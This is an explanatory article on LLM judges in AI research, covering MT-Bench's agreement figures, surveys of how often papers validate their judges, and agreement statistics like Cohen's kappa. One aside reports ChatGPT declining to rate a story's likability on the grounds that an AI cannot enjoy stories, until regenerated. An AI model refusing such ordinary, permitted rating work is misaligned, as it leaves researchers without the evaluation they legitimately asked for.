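# Unvalidated LLM judges in AI research: reproducibility, effects on later work, and disclosure norms

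## What an LLM judge is and what it means to check one

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that researchers prompt to score, label or compare the outputs of other AI systems, in place of a human evaluator. The practice began to spread rapidly in 2023. Researchers use judges to measure qualities that used to require a human reader, such as whether a summary is fluent or a chatbot's answer is helpful, and many AI papers now base their main result on these measurements. Validating a judge means comparing its verdicts with human labels, or with other labels there is reason to trust, on the task where researchers plan to use it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the field adopted judges faster than it validated them.

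### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an arithmetic problem that asks how much Benjamin pays for five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The correct answer is $280, but one chatbot answered $115 and another answered $295.

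To have the pair judged, the researchers paste the question and the two answers into a fixed template that labels the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". The grading instructions, called the rubric, appear above them. The default rubric of Zheng and colleagues tells the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The model must write a short explanation and then give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

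The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. It set up the sum correctly as 100 + 90 + 90, but gave the total as $295 and returned the verdict B. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same problem without the answers, it got $280. They concluded that the answers in the prompt had misled it.

Next, a script searches the judge's text for the verdict, which can fail when the judge doesn't follow the required format. When Zheng and colleagues tried a small open model, Vicuna-13B, as a judge, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its outputs broke the format, depending on the prompt. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, could not parse about 24% of the free-text verdicts from a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and moved to a structured output field that allows only "A", "B" or "tie". Researchers also have to decide what to do with verdicts they cannot parse. Bavaresco, Bernardi and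 colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, replaced them with random draws from the permitted labels, which keeps the number of items constant but pulls the judge's measured agreement with people towards chance.

LLM judges show position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A careful set-up therefore runs each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders only 65% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 only 24%.

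One verdict means little, so the last step is to aggregate hundreds of them. The simplest summary is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a model's answer to that of a fixed baseline model. To rank many models from scattered head-to-head results, researchers usually fit a Bradley–Terry model. It assigns each model *m* a strength ξ_m and sets the probability that *m* beats *m′* at

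1 / (1 + e^(ξ_m′ − ξ_m)).

Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of one unit gives about 73%. Sorting the models by fitted strength yields the leaderboard.

### Single scores, pairs and reference answers

A judge can also score one output at a time, say from 1 to 10. This scales better than comparing every pair, since ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, while scoring takes one pass per model. However, single scores may miss small differences between two answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Comparing every model with one baseline also avoids the growth in pairs, but the results then depend on the baseline.

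Whether to give the judge a reference answer is a separate choice. Zheng and colleagues tested its effect on ten maths questions, judging each with the two answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6. The number fell to 3 when the prompt included a reference solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand, without seeing the chatbots' answers. A travel blog post has no such answer key, and most judging of open-ended text is done without one.

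Such choices can change what a validation compares. SummEval is a set of news summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to check judges. Its human raters saw five summaries side by side and rated each from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three papers that checked judges against these ratings. The judges scored summaries alone or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Only one of the three papers gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used.

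### Why researchers turned to judges

Many of the older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference text. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a text written by a person. This is tolerable when good outputs resemble one another, but two good blog posts about a trip to Hawaii may share hardly a phrase, and Zheng and colleagues called both metrics ineffective for questions of that sort. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) note in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that metrics that compare neural representations instead of exact words have the same problem, because it is hard to collect references that cover the range of valid answers. Metrics that need no reference existed well before LLM judges, and some were trained neural models, but Dubois and colleagues cite work showing that features such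 as length heavily confounded those models' scores.

People can evaluate open-ended text, but they are slow and expensive, and a later team can rarely hire the same people. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) report that an English teacher charged $140 to rate 200 stories, and that collecting the human ratings took over a week, including recruitment. The best model they could query through an API did the job in a few hours for less than $5.

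Their paper, submitted in January 2023, was by their own account the first to propose LLMs as an alternative to human evaluation. The design was simple: give the models the same instructions, texts and questions as the human raters. Three certified English teachers and four language models rated 200 stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, a much weaker model, for grammar, cohesion, likability and relevance to the writing prompt. The teachers preferred the human stories on all four counts. So did text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, both from OpenAI. The other two models, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference, so the ability to follow instructions did not by itself make a model a usable judge. (ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability because, as an AI, it could not enjoy a story. Chiang and Lee regenerated the response until they got a number.)

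The model's ratings matched the teachers' much less closely on individual stories. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how similarly two raters order the same items, was between 0.12 and 0.22 for text-davinci-003 and the teachers on grammar, cohesion and likability, and around 0.4 on relevance. The teachers also agreed only weakly with each other on grammar, so the model's errors don't explain all of the mismatch. Still, the judge in the first paper on LLM judges ranked two groups of texts correctly but was a poor guide to any single text. Chiang and Lee recommended using LLM judges for quick checks during development and human raters before deployment.

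### What the 80% figure covered

Later in 2023, Zheng and colleagues used LLM judges to evaluate chatbots. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other, which gave the method credibility.

The questions came from MT-Bench, which the researchers wrote for the purpose. It has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Six models answered them, ranging from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself. For the human reference, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues call them experts to distinguish them from crowd workers, but they were not specialists matched to each question. For some maths and reasoning questions, they could consult a reference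 solution.

How one treats ties changes the result a great deal. For answers to the first turn, the agreement rates were:

| Who agrees with whom | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a rater | 85% | 66% |
| Two raters | 81% | 63% |
| A rater and the majority of raters | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The famous 85% figure comes from the column without ties. That column excludes every comparison that GPT-4 or the human judge called a tie. It also excludes those where GPT-4's verdict flipped when the answers were swapped, because these were counted as ties. This leaves 859 of 1,343 votes, so the 85% describes the clearer two thirds of the data.

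Comparing GPT-4's agreement with humans to humans' agreement among themselves also slightly favors GPT-4, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three raters. A fairer comparison is with how often a single rater matches the majority. GPT-4 falls 5 points short of that rate when ties are excluded and 15 points short when they are included.

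The choice of models also affects the agreement rate. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones, and a pool ranging from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 contains many lopsided pairs. Agreement with the human votes also does not necessarily show that a judge assessed the content of the answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes with predictors that used only the surface form of the answers.

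On general chat questions in 2023, GPT-4 agreed with a graduate student's preference about as often as another graduate student did. Agreement was similar in a sample of 3,000 votes from the public (87% excluding ties, 64% including them). But the study focused on helpfulness and, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, largely neglected safety. It also didn't test whether a judge could grade, for instance, a medical answer or a research proposal.

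### The benchmarks that followed

Those public votes came from Chatbot Arena, a website the same group launched in spring 2023. The site uses no LLM judge, though it is often mentioned alongside benchmarks that do. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site turns the votes into a Bradley–Terry ranking. The site later became LMArena, and had collected over 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

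AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are inexpensive automatic substitutes for Chatbot Arena. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the model under test. Arena-Hard, introduced in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024), uses 500 difficult prompts that an LLM filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. A judge grades each answer against a baseline's on a five-point scale, once in each order, for a total of 1,000 judgments at about $20 per model. The main validation offered for both benchmarks is that they rank models much as Chatbot Arena does. This system-level agreement doesn't establish how often the judge is right about a single answer.

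### Repeatable and still wrong

A judge's reliability is how consistent its results are when the measurement is repeated, and its validity is how well it measures the quality researchers say it measures. Chehbouni and colleagues take the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

The example of Benjamin's books shows the difference. Suppose someone sends the same prompt to the same version of GPT-4 ten times and gets B, with a total of $295, every time. The judge is perfectly reliable on this item, but it is wrong every time, and averaging the runs doesn't correct the error. If the verdict had varied between A, B and a tie, more runs would at least have shown the judge's usual answer.

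Those ten runs are a reproduction, which repeats a study with the same materials and method. A replication tests the conclusion with a new judge, new data or new human labels. Here the reproduction succeeds but confirms a mistake. Exposing it takes a replication, which could mean giving the two answers to a maths teacher, who would mark both wrong. A second language model might do as well as the teacher, or it might repeat the $295 error.

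Working judges can also be consistent but biased, as a judge that always picked the first answer would be. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Of those they reran, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test–retest reliability, 0.992 out of 1. It also had the worst position bias. When every pair is shown in both orders, the first position should win 50% of the time, but Qwen's figure was 19 percentage points away from that.

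Chen and colleagues compare a judge whose verdicts never change to a thermometer stuck on one reading. They define *S* as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and *R* as the probability that it changes after an edit that should. They prove that neither value limits the other. They then measured both on seven judges, using claims that either did or did not go beyond their scientific evidence. Human annotators decided which edits mattered. At one setting, the verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9% of the relevant ones.

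When a paper reports results scored by an LLM judge, a reader can ask whether the judge gives the same scores when rerun, whether its scores match those of competent people, and whether that match holds for the task being studied.

Whether a judge repeats its verdicts is the easiest question to test, and the answer is not always yes. Ayyagari found that verdicts changed between identical runs even with the model version fixed and the sampling randomness set to zero. Whether a judge agrees with people depends on who those people are. In the graded datasets that Bavaresco and colleagues collected, every model they tested agreed more closely with non-expert raters than with experts, so a judge validated against non-experts may still be a poor substitute for an expert.

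Researchers cannot tell from a validation on one task whether a judge will work on another. Bavaresco and colleagues ran 11 models on 20 datasets with human labels. They measured agreement with people on a scale corrected for chance, where 0 is no better than luck and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on an ordinary instruction-following set and 0.01 on a medical-safety set. The ranking of judges also changes with the task. Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges and found that Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, and close to last on JudgeBench, where they record which answer is correct.

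## How often papers check the judges they use

An LLM judge that works on one task may fail on another, so a paper that uses a judge needs evidence that it works on the paper's own task. Several research groups have counted how many papers provide this evidence. Their figures range from under 8% to 70%, largely because the groups counted different things as a check and used different sets of papers as the denominator.

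Checking a judge can be simple. The benchmark *LongDS-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents long data-analysis tasks and has an LLM judge mark the answers right or wrong. To test the judge, human annotators marked 450 of these answers, half of which the judge had accepted. The annotators saw the question, the correct answer and the agent's response, but not the judge's verdict. They agreed with the judge on 419 answers, or 93%. In 22 of the 31 disagreements, the judge had accepted an answer that the annotators rejected.

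### The count across four conferences

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They collected 14,171 main-conference papers published from 2020 to 2025 at four language-processing venues, ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and INLG. Three language models labelled each paper by whether it dealt with text generation, used automatic metrics, used an LLM judge, and had people evaluate the outputs. A majority vote settled each label, and a fourth model then checked the labels for the text-generation papers against the full text. The researchers kept the 30 most common tasks, such as dialogue, translation and summarization, and dropped tasks like code generation and maths, where a program can run the output or compare it with a known answer. This left 3,334 papers.

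Before 2023, fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the period, while the share using automatic metrics such as BLEU stayed at about 95%. LLM judges spread quickly from 2023 in papers on dialogue, summarization and question answering, but papers on machine translation hardly used them until 2025.

An older survey, de Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (2024), recorded the start of this rise. It covers 2,054 papers from 2020 to June 2024, drawn from the most-cited works that refer to OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-4 papers. Among papers that claimed state-of-the-art results, the share using LLM evaluators grew by 15 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o labelled whether each paper used an LLM evaluator. De Wynter checked these labels by hand for 96 papers and found 88.5% (±7 points)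 correct, with most errors being evaluators that GPT-4o had missed. The survey did not count how many papers validated their judges.

### One number, three denominators

Yang and colleagues did count this. Of their 3,334 papers, 679 used a judge, and 433 of those also included human evaluation. For the 433, they had a language model look for an explicit comparison between the two. The instructions asked for judge and human ratings of the same items, with a numerical measure of agreement. The model found such a comparison in 254 papers. Yang and colleagues report that number as a share of three different totals:

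| 254 papers as a share of | Result | What the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| 433 papers with both a judge and human evaluation | 58.7% | When authors had both kinds of result, how often did they compare them? |
| 679 papers with a judge | 37.4% | How often did authors who used a judge report validating it? |
| 3,334 text-generation papers | 7.6% | How much of this literature contains a validated judge? |

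The 37.4% figure is the best guide to whether a paper with judged results checked its judge. The abstract gives only the smallest figure, "fewer than 8% of papers", which is correct but easy to misread as meaning that more than 92% of judges went unchecked. Four fifths of the 3,334 papers had no judge to check, and many of them predate the use of LLM judges. The 58.7% figure overstates how often judges are checked because it leaves out the 246 papers that used a judge without any human evaluation.

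Yang and colleagues counted those 246 papers as unvalidated because their search for a comparison covered only papers that used both methods. Some of the 246 may have tested their judge on existing human labels without collecting new ratings, so the true rate could be somewhat higher than 37.4%.

However, the 254 papers qualified by reporting a comparison, whatever its result. A paper would count as validating its judge even if it found poor agreement on the quality the judge was supposed to measure and used the judge anyway. In 70 papers whose reported results researchers extracted by hand, the median correlation between judges and people was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence.

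The most recent papers do not seem to validate their judges more often. In 2025, 46% of all text-generation papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so roughly 35% of the papers that used a judge validated it.

The 179 papers that used both an LLM judge and human raters but did not compare their scores are harder to excuse. In 76.3% of them, the judge and the raters assessed at least one criterion in common. Yang and colleagues infer that a comparison was generally feasible but not reported. This is probably right for many of the papers, but the judge and the raters may have applied the same criterion to different items. If the judge scored 1,000 summaries for coherence and people scored 50 different ones, the scores could not be compared item by item.

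### How far to trust the extraction

Yang and colleagues used language models to read the papers in their survey, and they checked the models' answers against human annotations, the same kind of check they looked for in those papers. Eleven language-processing researchers annotated 110 papers, with two people reading each paper and a third settling disagreements. The models' final answers matched the human ones for 95% of papers on whether the paper used an LLM judge, and for 90% on whether it used human evaluation. The models found every paper in which the annotators saw a judge or human evaluation, but they also flagged some in which the annotators saw none. Many of the errors were on papers that did not really deal with text generation, and later filtering by task removed a good part of these. The adoption figures are therefore fairly reliable and, if anything, slightly high.

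The validation figure of 37.4% is less certain and only approximate, because researchers often disagree about whether a paper has validated its judge. Nine researchers annotated a separate sample of 90 papers, again with two readers for each. The model's answer on whether a paper validated its judge matched the merged human answer 88.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.67. But two human readers of the same paper agreed with each other only 75.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.45.

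(The models did badly at a related job. They recovered about 4 agreement scores per paper where people found about 14, apparently because converting PDFs to text had destroyed most of the tables. Yang and colleagues therefore used only the human annotations for the correlations.)

### Whether judges replaced people

Papers with an LLM judge were more likely than other papers to include human evaluation, even though judge use rose while human evaluation fell. Those trends look as if judges are replacing human evaluation, a possibility Yang and colleagues raise for dialogue, summarization and question answering. But from their counts, 64% of papers with a judge included human evaluation, against 48% of papers without one. After adjusting for year, task and venue, the ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.41).

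Yang and colleagues conclude that the growth in judge use does not mean that judges are replacing people. The regression supports the narrower claim that judges and human evaluation tend to appear in the same papers. Authors with large evaluation budgets may use every method available, and the data can't show whether those who used a judge would otherwise have hired more raters. Part of the overlap also comes from how papers are counted, because a paper that recruits people to check its judge will usually count as having human evaluation. The ratio does rule out the simple explanation that authors who adopt a judge stop using people.

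The decline in human evaluation barely remains after the same adjustment. Papers from 2025 were 0.86 times as likely to include it as papers from 2020, and the confidence interval reaches 1.00. The difference between tasks was much larger, with papers on translation or question answering about half as likely to include human evaluation as papers on other tasks.

De Wynter found that papers relying on LLM evaluators alone were extremely rare. This is consistent with the 246 papers that had a judge and no human raters, because "alone" in that survey also means without automatic metrics, which nearly every paper reports. More worryingly, the survey also found that papers claiming language models can reason often used LLM evaluators without human ones, while papers claiming they cannot tended to use human evaluation alone.

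### Counts from narrower fields

The lowest validation rate among papers that had something to validate comes from research on uncertainty estimation, which attaches confidence scores to a model's answers. A good method scores correct answers higher than wrong ones, so researchers need to know which answers are correct to test it. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing papers, for work on this topic from 2020 to March 2026. They filtered by keyword and then read the candidates themselves, which left 67 papers. Of these, 61 used an automated judge to determine which answers were correct, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) validated that judge against human judgments.

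That 23% covers more than LLM judges, because Ilia and Aziz use "judge" for any automatic way of deciding correctness, including word overlap with a reference answer and exact string matching. Only 26 of the 67 papers used an LLM, and the survey does not give a separate validation rate for them. Authors may feel less need to validate string matching than an LLM judge, though Ilia and Aziz found exact matching to be among the worst judges in one of their tests.

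In healthcare, most studies involved a human expert at some stage. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) searched six databases and screened 11,727 records from January 2020 to January 2026. It included 49 studies, 16 of which came from citation tracking and other searches outside the databases. Thirteen of the 49 (26.5%) involved no human expert. The other 36 had a median of three human evaluators, but a few had far more. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria, drew on 262 physicians.

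The 73.5% figure measures expert involvement, which is broader than validation. Li and colleagues describe three kinds: experts wrote or labelled reference answers, rated the same outputs as the judge, or reviewed a sample of the judge's work afterwards without comparing verdicts item by item. Yang and colleagues would not have counted the last of these as validation. The experts ranged from board-certified doctors to graduate students, and six studies did not give their credentials. Tests for known judge biases were even less common. Thirty-six studies reported none, and only three tested for position bias, although that test requires no medical expertise.

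The highest rate comes from work in languages other than English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) began with 650 papers in the ACL Anthology whose titles or abstracts mention LLM judges. Of these, 49 also mentioned multilingual work or low-resource languages (those with little labelled data). Reading the 49 showed that 33 actually used a language model as an evaluator. Of those 33, 23 (70%) compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, two tested only whether the judge was consistent with itself, and eight did not check it at all.

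Several differences in design push this figure above Yang and colleagues' 37.4%. Existing trusted labels counted as a human reference, and papers needed to check the judge in only one language. The search also selected papers that mention the judge in the title or abstract, and some of these are studies of judges, which would almost certainly test them. A survey of full texts also includes papers that use the judge as a tool and mention it only in the evaluation section, and these are probably the least likely to validate it.

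The checks were also uneven across languages, which the 70% figure does not show. One of the 33 papers built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Three of the eight papers with no check judged text in low-resource languages, including Nepali and Yorùbá. The multilingual review concludes that validation is not rare in this area but that researchers often skip it for low-resource languages. Judges are also more likely to be wrong in these languages. Studies that tested them there found lower agreement with people, for example in Bengali and Odia, or a tendency to score too generously.

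### Why so many papers skip the check

None of these surveys asked authors why they had not validated their judges, so any explanation has to rest on indirect evidence.

The usual explanation for not checking judges is cost. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that expert ratings are costly and hard to scale, while a language model produces ratings quickly and cheaply. Chiang and Lee's story ratings showed the same price difference. But cost explains why researchers use judges better than why they don't check them, because a check needs human labels for only a sample of the outputs. Ilia and Aziz had people label 100 answers for each combination of model and question set, and found this enough to tell good judges from bad ones, though the answers were short and factual and they warn that other tasks may need more. Cost is an even weaker explanation for the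 179 papers that already included a human evaluation.

This explanation is more plausible where qualified raters are scarce. A team can't recruit cardiologists or Yorùbá speakers as easily as graduate students who read English. The median of three evaluators in the healthcare studies fits this explanation, but researchers may instead have seen no need for more. Another obstacle, according to Kim, is that researchers have very little guidance on how much human review to keep. Someone willing to pay for labels may not know whether 50 or 500 would be enough.

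The evidence on speed is weaker. De Wynter's survey found that ethics sections, statistical tests and the release of code and data all became less common between 2023 and 2024, while the number of papers grew rapidly. De Wynter attributes the decline to rushed research in a field where authors feel pressure to keep up and peer review is overloaded. This explanation may well be right, but the survey didn't measure how rushed the research was or how often papers validated their judges.

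For some papers there is direct evidence of another reason: the researchers treated the judge as already validated. The multilingual review describes a paper that used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified the choice by citing earlier work on the model's multilingual coverage. Another paper translated the MT-Bench questions into Arabic and relied on evidence that GPT-4 was reliable in English. The review says the method is popular partly because of its perceived high correlation with human judgments, but notes that researchers have often confirmed this correlation for only a few languages. Ilia and Aziz call it a gamble to reuse a choice of judge from published work in a new setting. No one has counted how often researchers assume that a judge is already validated.

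Reviewers' expectations may also affect how often papers check their judges. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises peer reviewers to look for human validation unless the authors have other evidence that their measurements are valid, and warns that agreement between several language models is not enough. It also concedes that human validation may be the hardest of its guidelines to assess, since reviewers often have to weigh conceptual arguments. This advice does not show what reviewers ask for in practice, or how often they accept an unvalidated judge.

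The best evidence that such expectations change behaviour comes from the limitations section, which the ACL conferences made compulsory in 2022. According to de Wynter, the share of papers with one rose by about 40% and then held steady, while ethics sections and statistical tests became less common. De Wynter credits the requirement but did not separate the papers by venue, so the link is plausible but unproven. A rule on judge validation might meet more resistance, because authors can write a limitations section without collecting new data.

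## Measuring agreement between a judge and people

Authors who validate a judge usually report one number for how well it agreed with people. The simplest such number is exact match, the share of items on which the judge and the human gave the same label. The 93% for the LongDS-Bench judge and the 85% for GPT-4 on MT-Bench are both exact-match rates. Exact match is easy to understand, but a judge can score high on it while hardly telling good answers from bad ones.

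### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose a judge and a human each label the same 100 answers as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90 of them. Their labels compare as follows:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Human accepts | 82 | 8 |
| Human rejects | 8 | 2 |

The judge and the human each accepted 90 of 100 answers and agreed on 84, so exact match is 84%. But the judge rejected only two of the ten answers the human rejected. Agreement is high mainly because both accepted most answers. A judge that accepted 90 answers at random would agree with the human on 82% on average. Both would accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

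Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It takes the amount by which the observed agreement p_o exceeds the chance agreement p_e, and divides it by the largest amount possible:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11, so the judge's agreement with people was about a ninth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

One problem with kappa is that it depends on the mix of labels as well as on the judge. A judge that correctly labels 90% of acceptable answers and 90% of unacceptable ones has a κ of 0.80 if half the answers are acceptable, but 0.59 if nine in ten are. A difference in κ between two datasets may therefore come from their mix of labels rather than from the judge's accuracy.

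Kappa also doesn't show which way the judge errs. A judge that wrongly accepts 15 answers and wrongly rejects 5 has the same exact match and the same κ as one with those two numbers reversed, but the first would raise the scores in a paper and the second would lower them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) point out in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that almost every common agreement statistic has this problem. Papers can fix it by printing the table of counts, known as a confusion matrix.

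Such a table can also show where the disagreement comes from. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge gave one of three labels to fields in bibliography entries. A person relabelled 521 of the fields and agreed with the judge on 419 of them (80.4%, κ = 0.67). Of the 102 disagreements, 44 were of the same kind, with the judge choosing one particular label and the person another. Much of the disagreement came from two of the nine types of field, the entry type and the DOI (a paper's permanent identifier). Without those two, κ was 0.84. To check whether its conclusions depended on the judge, the paper also ranked the models using only the 94.1% of fields that string matching could settle, and the ranking stayed the same.

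A small sample can also make κ much less certain than its two decimals suggest. In the example of 100 answers, an approximate 95% confidence interval for κ runs from −0.14 to 0.36, because only ten answers test whether the judge can spot a bad one. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) compared language models with a legal expert on whether extracted passages explained the outcome of human-rights cases. Several models had a κ between 0.2 and 0.4, conventionally called fair agreement, but the sample was 30 documents, and the confidence intervals showed that the scores were not reliable.

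### What a trivial judge would score

An easy way to test an exact-match figure is to compare it with the score of a judge that always gives the same answer. In the example above, a judge that accepted all 100 answers would match the human on 90 of them, six more than the actual judge did.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied how often language models invent citations. Its pipeline looks up each citation in databases such as Crossref and PubMed, and an LLM judge with web search then re-examines those the databases did not confirm. The pipeline matched the human labels on 48 of 50 citations (96%). Always answering "real" would have matched 44 (88%), only four fewer. At most six citations in the sample could therefore show whether the pipeline catches fakes.

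The judge still seems to have been useful. The database lookups alone agreed with human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, because they could not distinguish nonexistent citations from those the databases do not cover. But the 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, and all the human labels came from one annotator, a limitation Naboulsi acknowledges.

Some judges approve almost everything. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project at the National University of Singapore, had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If nine in ten pieces of feedback were correct, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 89% of the time, slightly below the 90% for a judge that accepted everything.

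### Ties, abstentions and unreadable verdicts

Besides the clear yes-or-no verdicts discussed so far, LLM judges also return ties, refusals, "cannot assess" and text that no script can parse. Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on LLM judges and evaluators reported agreement. Some papers excluded these outputs and others counted them as one of the ordinary labels, but they almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

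To show that it matters, they took one set of 100 judgments in which both the human and the judge could answer "met", "not met" or "cannot assess", and scored it three ways:

| Treatment of "cannot assess" | Items counted | Exact match | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave these items out | 70 | 71.4% | 0.416 |
| Count it as "not met" | 100 | 70.0% | 0.394 |
| Keep it as a third label | 100 | 60.0% | 0.370 |

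All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Leaving out items with abstentions measures agreement only where both the human and the judge gave a verdict, so a judge could improve its score by abstaining on hard items. A κ of 0.7 means much less if the judge abstained on 40% of the items than if it abstained on 5%. Counting abstentions as "not met" keeps every item but treats an abstention the same as a confident verdict that the answer fails.

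When a judge grades several criteria, the measured agreement also depends on how the criteria are combined. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion with a κ of 0.9 and a hard, rarely met one with a κ of 0.2. The average is 0.55, but pooling all the decisions before calculating κ gives about 0.85 because the easy criterion dominates. A paper could report either number as its judge's agreement with people.

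Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, κ was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points lower than exact match for every judge. The treatment of ties also helps explain this gap. The judge with the highest κ, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 84.9% and a κ of 0.51.

Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. MT-Bench has three labels (A, B and tie), and if people and judges use them about equally often, chance agreement is a third. An exact match of 84.9% would then give a κ of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because the exact-match figure leaves out comparisons that the human called a tie, while κ appears to include them. With chance agreement at a third, a κ of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement when ties are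 counted, which is close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 on the same benchmark. On this estimate, ties and chance each account for about half of the gap.

On RewardBench, where every item has one preferred and one rejected answer, the average gap was only about 10 points, close to what the chance correction alone would produce. Norman and colleagues are right to warn that exact match makes judges look better than they are, but part of the MT-Bench gap comes from comparing two different sets of items.

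### What agreement with people can miss

Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, was highly repeatable but had severe position bias. Its test–retest reliability was 0.988, yet it favoured one position by 12.5 percentage points over an even split. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model from the same family, had almost no position bias, so it isn't safe to assume that related models have the same faults.

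Exact-match agreement revealed little about position bias. Qwen 3 8B matched the human labels on 81% of MT-Bench comparisons, only four points below the best judge, yet it changed its verdict on 19% of the comparisons when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. On the harder JudgeBench, it changed its verdict on 37%. Researchers therefore need to test for position bias separately. None of the 21 judges showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers on MT-Bench, but Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and caution against assuming that the result holds for other prompts.

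### Comparing rankings

Many papers use a judge to find out which system is best, and for that purpose its ranking of the systems matters more than any single verdict. The usual measure is a rank correlation. Kendall's tau (τ) looks at every pair of systems and counts the pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order (C) and in the opposite order (D). For *n* systems without ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

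Five systems make ten pairs. If the judge swaps two neighbours in the ranking and gets everything else right, nine pairs are in the correct order and one is reversed, so Kendall's τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. This value doesn't depend on where the swap occurs or how close the two systems' scores were, even though only a swap at the top changes which system ranks first. Spearman's correlation, the other common choice, depends on how many places each system moved, so one large displacement lowers it more than several small ones.

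Neither measure detects a judge that scores every system too high. If the judge adds two points to the score people would give each system, its ranking still matches people's ranking and τ is 1. This is harmless on a leaderboard but not in a paper that reports the score itself, such as the share of a model's answers that are safe.

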